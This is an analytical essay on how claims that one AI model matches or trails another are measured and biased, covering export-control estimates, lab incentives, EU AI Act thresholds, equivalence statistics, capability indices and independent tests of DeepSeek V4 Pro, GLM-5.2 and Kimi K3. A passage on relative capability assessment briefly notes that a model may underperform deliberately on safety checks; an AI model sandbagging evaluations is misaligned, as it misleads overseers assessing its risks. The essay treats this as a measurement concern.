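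Two days after Ren's interview, Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presents this as a reply to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground. Kessler's department administers the export controls, and a low estimate suggested that they were working. But he also warned against a false sense of security and said that China was catching up quickly, which someone interested only in defending the controls might have left out.

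In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The government would take a 25 percent surcharge, and Nvidia could regain billions of dollars in lost business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The next day Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), citing one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, reported that Trump had judged the security risk lower because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

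The word "systems" matters because a system can compete by using more chips rather than better ones. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that officials had reviewed Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. Its Nvidia competitor, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72. If Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to compete with that system, it hasn't matched the chip inside it. Even if the CloudMatrix rivals Nvidia's best system, that would be little evidence that a single Ascend is as good as an H200.

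The same unnamed person said officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. Bloomberg had earlier reported plans for 600,000. If "a few million" means at least two million, the new estimate was at least ten times what Kessler had given Congress for 2025. Output can grow quickly, so the officials weren't necessarily contradicting Kessler. But Kessler was defending the controls, and the much higher estimate came when it helped to justify relaxing them, so officials should publish the calculation behind it.

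None of this shows that Huang's comparison caused the decision. Huang had long lobbied against the controls, as DW notes, but officials also did their own review and had other arguments. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* cites aides who wanted to keep American buyers about 18 months ahead and Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Blackwell chips remained banned.

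Later events don't settle how good Huawei's chips were. Within a week, the White House's David Sacks, who supported the sales, said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In 2026 exports stalled, and eWeek's *Jensen Huang* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company had "largely conceded" China to Huawei. Buyers might turn down the H200 because Huawei's chips are as good, because their government wants a domestic industry, or because Washington could cut off the supply again.

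### Laboratories on their foreign rivals

Competitors can also gain from a low estimate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, and American technology shares fell sharply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money, though the savings were far smaller than people were suggesting. He added that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained well ahead on many tests.

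Anthropic competes with DeepSeek for customers, so Amodei had a commercial reason to play down DeepSeek's model. He was also arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, but that motive could push an estimate either way. A supporter of controls can say that China is behind, which suggests the controls work, or that it is catching up, which makes them seem urgent. Opponents have a similar choice. Readers therefore can't tell from someone's policy preference alone whether their estimate is likely to be too high or too low. Amodei did at least give a lag in months and name a reference system, so other people could check his estimate.

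The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 gave American laboratories similarly conflicting incentives. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that a cheaper model near the frontier threatened their prices and valuations, and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. An American laboratory would therefore want to deny to investors that K3 had caught up. But it might prefer to tell lawmakers that K3 had caught up, because tougher safety rules, as Axios also pointed out, could slow American companies just as China accelerated.

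A developer can accept a rival's score but dispute what it means by accusing the rival of copying. O'Brien reports that Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of improperly using distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Beijing called such claims "groundless". American companies build on Chinese work too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its main products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

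Whether the accusation is true matters for forecasts but does not change how well K3 performs today. A laboratory that relies on a rival's answers may find it hard to overtake that rival, and could fall behind if the public loses access to the best models. One of the Chinese commentators on Mythos worried about this.

### When it pays to be behind

Some leaders of Chinese AI laboratories have said publicly that they are behind. Two days after Z.ai's listing, its founder Tang Jie told a conference in Beijing that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang's remark could have lowered Z.ai's share price, so it carries some weight as a statement against his own interest. But it could also have supported the case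 for more chips and research money.

European law gives developers another reason to make modest claims about their models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2025.

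The legal definition is an equivalence claim, but it doesn't specify the margin or the exact tests. The Act therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will be met. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

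The presumption is rough. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it covers Mistral Large 2 but not DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher. A developer just above the threshold has to satisfy both its customers and the Commission, which can also read the launch announcements meant for customers.

A developer can also gain from a low score in its own safety checks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes relative capability assessment, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. The developer can clear the new model by showing that it is broadly less capable than a model considered safe without safeguards, or by showing that it is about as capable as a model with specific safeguards and applying similar ones.

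This saves a lot of work, and it is reasonable if the comparison is fair. The Forum recommends prompting both models in the same way and checking that test answers haven't leaked into the training data. Developers should also make sure that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. Even a fair comparison can miss a new ability, such as operating a computer, so a model that has learned one may need a separate assessment even if it does worse on ordinary benchmarks.

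Small differences can also add up. Suppose a developer treats two models as equally capable if they are within 2 points of each other, and each new model is 2 points better than the last. If the developer compares each new model only with the previous one, the fifth new model will pass despite being 10 points better than the original, fully tested model. Comparing every new model with the original would prevent this.

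Some safety policies also give developers a reason to rate a rival highly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since rewritten, contained a similar clause covering rivals that had reached a dangerous level or were about to.

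The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's precautions achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the clauses make a company the judge of a comparison from which it would benefit. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is useful only if outsiders can see the tests. The requirement to announce the change at least gives them a chance to ask for them.

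### What a false claim can cost

Securities law is strictest about the documents that companies use to sell shares. Charltons' *Potential liabilities in connection with the publication of a prospectus*, a law firm's guide to the Hong Kong rules, describes civil and criminal liability for misstatements. Directors, promoters and anyone who authorised the prospectus can be liable. According to Charltons, the regulator counts a listing's sponsors among those who authorised the prospectus, while an expert is liable only for statements made as an expert. These provisions don't cover a launch announcement, because it isn't a prospectus.

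Advertising law covers more ordinary boasts. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The slogan amounted to a claim that the product matched a human lawyer. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was equal to a lawyer's, and had not hired any lawyers to check it. An order that became final in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The company may no longer advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

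DoNotPay settled, so no court decided how its chatbot compared with a lawyer. But the case shows that a company can face legal action for claiming equivalence without testing it. Most AI developers would have an easier defence because they do run tests and can point to the favourable ones. American law also tends to treat vague praise as puffery that no reasonable buyer would rely on, so calling a model "frontier-level" is legally safer than claiming a specific score. The $193,000 settlement was also much less than a flattering comparison can add to a company's value.

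These laws mostly concern what companies tell buyers and investors about their own products. They give little protection against a chief executive who overrates a competitor's chips in an interview or underrates a competitor's model in an essay. Understating one's own model's abilities to a regulator is riskier. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

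## How equality and lag are measured

Two models aren't necessarily equally good just because the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. Suppose one model gets 8 out of 10 questions right and another gets 5. Luck could easily produce a difference this large between equally good models, so it isn't significant. But most pairs of models would show no significant difference on a ten-question test, including many where one model is much better. If people accept "not significantly different" as "equal", a developer that wants to claim a match has an incentive to run a small test.

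### Testing for equality

Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug gets about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Companies used to do this by testing for a difference, finding none, and calculating that the study would probably have caught a large one. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared this approach with a procedure called two one-sided tests and found the second better in most cases.

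An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two products are equal and looks for evidence against that. Schuirmann's procedure starts by assuming that they differ by at least the margin. One test has to rule out that the new product is worse by that much, and the other has to rule out that it is better by that much. A researcher can do both at once by calculating a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90 percent rather than the usual 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent chance of error.)

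For generic drugs, the interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent of the original's average blood level. A drug at 93 percent, with an interval from 88 to 98, passes even though its difference from the original is statistically significant. A drug at exactly 100 percent, with an interval from 75 to 133, fails because the study was too small to rule out a large difference.

The same method works for models. Suppose the leading model gets 80 percent of 200 questions right, and a challenger gets 78 percent of a different 200. The 90 percent interval for the challenger's score runs from about 9 points worse than the leader's to 5 points better. The test is too small to show that the models differ, because the interval includes zero, or that they are equal within 5 points, because it extends beyond 5 points worse.

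But the same result would count as a match with a margin of 10 points, so a developer that chooses its margin after seeing the scores can turn an inconclusive result into a match. Regulators set the margin for generic drugs, but nobody sets one for AI models, so researchers have to justify their own. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compared two methods of reading a model's internal state, set its margin at twice a tolerance measured in the same study. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used 10 points to match the width of its difficulty bands.

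*NOLLI* also reports models that pass an equivalence test despite a significant difference. On 900 pairs of matching puzzles, four of the twelve models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all twelve passed the equivalence test. Whether 4.8 points is small depends on the purpose. Under a 3-point margin, the model with that gap would have failed.

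### Using the same questions for both models

In the 200-question example, one model might have received an easier set of questions than the other. Giving both models the same questions removes that source of uncertainty. Suppose the models are both right or both wrong on 188 of the 200 questions. On the other 12, only the leader is right 8 times and only the challenger is right 4 times. The scores are still 80 and 78 percent, but the interval now runs from the challenger being 4.8 points worse than the leader to 0.8 points better, so the models are equal within 5 points.

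If the two models had disagreed on 40 questions, with only the leader right on 22 and only the challenger right on 18, both scores would be unchanged. But the interval would run from the challenger being about 7 points worse to 3 points better, and the claim would fail.

The number of questions needed to show that two models are equal within a given margin depends on how often the models disagree, and not directly on how hard the questions are. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates this number for compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely so that they can run on cheaper hardware. A compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14 percent of questions on MMLU and 5 percent on GPQA, a harder science test, so showing equality within 2 points takes about 2,164 MMLU questions or 749 GPQA questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number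 needed.

These figures are too low. Singh meant them to give two equal models an 80 percent chance of passing, but the formula gives only about 60 percent. Equal models can fail because either one happens to score too far ahead, and the formula counts only one of these cases. For an 80 percent chance, the numbers should be nearly 40 percent higher, or about 3,000 questions on MMLU. Models from different developers probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, which raises the number further. If they disagree on a quarter of the questions, showing equality within 2 points takes about 5,400 questions and within 5 points about 860, while some popular mathematics tests have 30.

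Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to rerun the comparison. Five gave too little information to assess at all. Some or all of the claims may still be true, but a reader can't tell from what the claimants published. The audit covers only compressed models, where the claimant can test the original at any time. A developer claiming to match a rival's model often can't test that model as freely.

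### Equal scores, different answers

Two models with the same accuracy may still get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals on seven benchmarks. The scores differed by 2 percent or less, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The changes can cancel out, even though compression damages the model, because wrong answers change more often than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers, which makes a small disturbance more likely to change them. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, compression changed 5 percent of the right answers on MMLU and 13 percent of the wrong ones. Each question has four options, so a wrong answer that changes has at least roughly a one in three chance of becoming right.

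When GPT-4 judged a set of two-turn conversations, compressed models with many changed answers on multiple-choice tests did significantly worse than the originals they had seemed to match.

Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records. The compressed model and the original had identical scores in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. In a separate experiment, models compressed by two different methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions but disagreed on almost 18 percent of them. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression reversed which method scored higher.

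This matters most to someone replacing one model with another in a working product, because software built around the first model's specific behavior may break even if the second is just as good on average.

### Turning many tests into one number

Most claims that one model matches another in overall ability rest on several benchmarks. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but an average counts a point on an easy test the same as a point on a hard one, and it is misleading if some models have no scores on the hard tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, avoids both problems by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together.

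CAISI (2026) used the simplest version to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

probability that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains, including mathematics and hacking, and to each benchmark within a domain.

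CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80 percent is odds of 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a gap of 460 points, DeepSeek's odds are GPT-5.5's divided by 10^(460/400), or about 14.1. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 percent of the time, DeepSeek's odds would be 4 ÷ 14.1, or about 0.28, a success rate of about 22 percent.

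The same 460 points can look large or small depending on the task:

| Stronger model's success rate | Success rate of a model 460 points lower |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 20% | 2% |

If the stronger model almost never fails, the weaker one can look fairly close, and on even easier tests the gap nearly disappears. All five models in CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 scored between 97 and 100 percent on a 30-question mathematics test. A developer can therefore make its model appear level with the leader, without misreporting any results, by choosing tests on which both models score near the maximum.

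The table applies to single tasks, so it can't be used to convert one benchmark score into another. On a set of software bugs, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent. If every bug were equally hard, the formula would give DeepSeek V4 Pro 23 percent. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks shows a smaller gap, because both models solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. The formula may also fit that benchmark badly.

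### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses a similar method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but fits whole benchmark scores rather than individual tasks. It also gives each benchmark a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In the current version, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

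A benchmark's slope greatly affects how far behind a model appears. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning, have the same difficulty on this scale. But a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the leading model scores 80 percent on both, a model 8 index points behind should score about 68 percent on WeirdML and 43 percent on ARC-AGI. A claimant could therefore describe the same model as 12 or 37 percentage points behind, depending on which test they cited.

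A model's index score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores as new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in Epoch's October 2025 data, but less than 3 points below by May 2026. Part of the change may come from Epoch's decision to score each model once instead of scoring each of its settings separately. Point gaps from different years are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index.

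### What one number leaves out

An overall score can't show where a model is strong. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points overall, but its lead is 39 percentage points on hacking challenges (71 percent to 32) and just 3 points on one of the mathematics tests. If two models take the same tasks and solve the same number of them, after weighting, CAISI's formula rates their ability as equal, even if they solved completely different tasks. A company that needs a model for cybersecurity should therefore draw a different conclusion from the same two overall scores than a company that needs a mathematics tutor.

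The weights are partly a matter of taste. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a widely used index that is a weighted average with no adjustment for difficulty. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version gives office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each, spread over nine tests. CAISI gives a fifth of the weight to hacking, which has no category of its own in the Artificial Analysis index, so a model that is good at hacking will look better on CAISI's scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

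*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four abilities instead of giving it one overall score, partly because a single scale of difficulty doesn't make sense when some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

The estimates also depend on having enough models to compare. Psychologists usually fit these formulas to large numbers of students, while CAISI had 35 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Some methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were close together. Equivalence claims are usually about frontier models, whose abilities do tend to be close together.

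### Measuring a lag in months

Few people know what a gap of 8 index points means, so analysts often convert gaps into months. The usual measure, a backward-looking lag, is how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model.

Backward-looking and forward-looking lag can differ a lot. Suppose the best closed model scored 105 in June and improved by 2 points a month, reaching 117 in December. The best open model reaches 105 in December and is improving by 1 point a month. The backward-looking lag is 6 months, but the forward-looking lag is 12 months, the time the open model needs to reach 117 at its current rate. Policymakers who want to know how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available need the forward-looking figure, but nobody can measure it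 when they ask.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In two studies, Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had lagged by about three months on average since January 2023, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 index points.

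This convention treats "not significantly different" as "equal", so noisier scores produce a shorter lag. Epoch discloses the convention and reports that the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four if an open model had to have the higher score. Epoch adds that its four-month estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

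### Public and private tests

In May 2026, Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs WeirdML, published a study that measured how much private benchmarks matter. It used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose tasks developers can't download. Ihle's team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

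The team estimated from about 110 such crossings that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models made little difference after mid-2024.

The most likely explanation is that open-model developers train more heavily on tasks resembling the public tests, or don't fully remove test questions from their training data. Ihle's team suspects that something similar affects the private tests, though less strongly. The team also suspects that the gap is larger on real work than on either kind of test, but calls this speculation.

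The private gap might also look larger than it is for other reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve the models with subtle faults. Some of the private tests also aren't completely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and the tasks in ARC-AGI pass through the developers' own services during testing. If this raised the closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long. And the first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, which favours closed models if testers run more of them.

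The data for public tests also have problems. About 70 percent of the scores on one older mathematics benchmark came from developers' own reports. Many benchmarks lacked scores for some important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. The researchers overruled it only to include crossings it had rejected.

The method Ihle's team uses also tends to give longer lags than Epoch's. For example, a new open model might jump from 20 to 40 percent on a test when one closed model had reached 25 percent ten months earlier and another had reached 40 percent five months earlier. Ihle's team counts both gaps, so its average lag is more than five months, while a method that counts only the most recent match gives five.

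The two groups' estimates differ because they use different tests and different definitions of catching up, not because they cover different models. Almost all the data came from Epoch's collection of benchmark results. Ihle's estimate of 4–6 months on public tests is very close to Epoch's, which is four months under the lenient rule and six under the strict one. The private-test figure of 8–10 months is the better guide to unfamiliar work, though the true lag there could easily be a month or two shorter. CAISI, whose tests included two held-out ones, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

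The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months in understanding how to assemble IKEA furniture.

### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the scale matters, because several groups measured it on different scales at about the same time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to look for the earliest closed model with at least the same score. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged four tests of coding, research and office work.

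| Scale | Closest earlier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's launch claim, for coding | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) or slightly better | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking only | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| SemiAnalysis average (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
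| Epoch index, higher score required | still just below GPT-5.2 | more than 6 months |

The longest lags in the table are about three times as long as the one in Z.ai's claim. In *GLM-5.2 Is the New Best Open Model*, an independent commentator thought a case could be made for a lag of 4–7 months, leaving out Anthropic's Mythos models and some of the features GLM-5.2 lacks. None of these figures means that GLM-5.2 was that close to the best model available in June. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

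Analysts disagree on whether open models are catching up. Ihle's team found that the lag has been growing since January 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at almost 10 months in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues found that in each new era of AI, open models took about half as long to catch up as in the one before.

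Some of these findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open models took to match the first closed models of each era. Open models can match those quickly even while the newest closed models pull further ahead. Cloutier and colleagues also chose new benchmarks for each era, whereas yaroslavvb applied today's hard tests to old models, whose low scores are hard to rank. The open model Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own average, but staff at their firm still prefer Fable for daily work.

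GLM-5.2's 3.4-month lag was measured on the Artificial Analysis index and Ihle's 8–10 months on private tests, so the difference between them does not show that open models caught up by about five months between May and June 2026.

Forecasts also depend on the scale. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* bases its date on extending the narrowing of the gap on the Artificial Analysis index. Ihle's team found a growing lag, and extending that trend would never produce a date.

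### Choosing which tests to report

With so many scales available, a developer can quote the one that suits it. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque and colleagues measured how much this kind of choice can change the ranking of methods for predicting series of numbers, such as sales or electricity use. Papers introducing new methods in that field usually report results on about four datasets. By picking four datasets that favoured each method, the researchers could present 46 percent of the methods as the best and 77 percent as among the top three.

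Benchmarks for language models may agree with one another more than those forecasting datasets do, which would leave less room for selection. But the study reached a similar conclusion to the earlier example of a developer that published its best four tests out of ten, and unlike that example, it used real results. In the study, using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40 percent. CAISI guarded against selection by committing to its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results.

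## Developers' own results compared with independent tests

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, its results placed the model about six months further behind the leading models than DeepSeek's own results did. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. Government testers later found that two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, did worse on some tests than launch results or user votes had suggested.

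### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek claimed less for V4 than its figures implied. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company claimed that V4 matched GPT-5.4 in programming contests. But it wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed the leading models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It also ranked V4 slightly below the best closed models for agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of such work, V4 approached but did not match Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

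DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published only V4's best results either. It compared V4 with Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks, and Opus won 13 of them, mostly by small margins.

CAISI ran nine tests. The table combines the three mathematics tests and leaves out GPT-5.5, which did best on nearly every test. GPT-5.4 mini is a small American model that CAISI used to compare costs.

| Test | Tasks public? | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
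|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests, average | yes | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA (science) | yes | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | yes | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | yes | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | yes | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | no | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly not | 63% | no score | 46% |

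V4 beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics and roughly equalled it at science, but scored 14 to 17 points lower on the last three tests. DeepSeek's report doesn't include those three, but their absence isn't evidence that DeepSeek hid bad results, because CAISI built two of the tests itself and has never released the tasks in PortBench.

CAISI measured almost the same GPQA score for V4 as the 90.1 percent DeepSeek reported. So DeepSeek probably didn't inflate that score, and CAISI probably didn't run a faulty copy of the model. Much of the disagreement must come from the choice of tests.

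DeepSeek and CAISI got different results on the same test, SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. CAISI's score was therefore almost 7 points lower for V4 but only about 2 points lower for Opus. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit. DeepSeek used its own harness, which allowed up to 500 steps per task. Chance may also have played a part, since CAISI later gave V4's score a standard error of 2.8 points.

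CAISI also weights its five domains equally, and the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test of their domain among the nine. If V4's overall score came from those nine tests alone, the three on which it trailed badly made up half of it.

DeepSeek's estimate that V4 trailed the frontier by "3 to 6 months" fairly describes its results on well-known public benchmarks. CAISI's estimate of eight months is based on a different mix of tests, which gives a lot of weight to hacking and unfamiliar problems. Neither estimate supports the claim that V4 matched the frontier in April 2026.

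### GLM-5.2

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, assuming the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability resembled GPT-5.2's. Both could be true if GLM-5.2 were unusually good at coding.

Z.ai's own results suggested that its model was about as good as the leading ones. According to The Decoder, Z.ai reported a score of 74.4 percent on FrontierSWE, a test of programming projects that take hours or days. That score was one point behind Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

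CAISI found much larger gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. In PortBench, a model rewrites a working command-line program in another language and is scored on how many hidden checks the new version passes. The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also scored far below Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

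In science and mathematics, by contrast, the two models' scores were mostly close. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA against 90.9 for Opus 4.8, and averaged 97.3 percent on the three mathematics tests against 96.7. Opus led by 5 points on FrontierScience. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without it, the model's scores on those tests were 5 to 10 percent lower.

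Z.ai's claim fails on both of CAISI's software tests, including the public one, which developers can prepare for. It may still hold for long projects like those in FrontierSWE, which CAISI didn't run. Buyers who want a model for such projects would need someone other than Z.ai to repeat the FrontierSWE comparison.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI claimed less for Kimi K3 than the press did. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (16 July 2026), the company said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though it beat the other models tested. Moonshot also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two.

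Axios said that America's commanding lead was gone. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. In the launch post, that word describes K3's performance in one experiment, in which models tried to speed up code for graphics chips.

K3's best independent result was first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 also tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives the front-end ratings as 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5. That 44-point lead is clear but not huge, since on the usual scale for such ratings it means winning about 56 percent of direct contests.

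A week after the launch, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a joint study of K3's hacking ability. The results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) were much worse than the Arena votes:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
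| Simulated network, attempts completed (of 10) | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks solved at the hardest level (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The 76 percent figure and GLM-5.2's zero at the hardest level both come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The two institutes called the study preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

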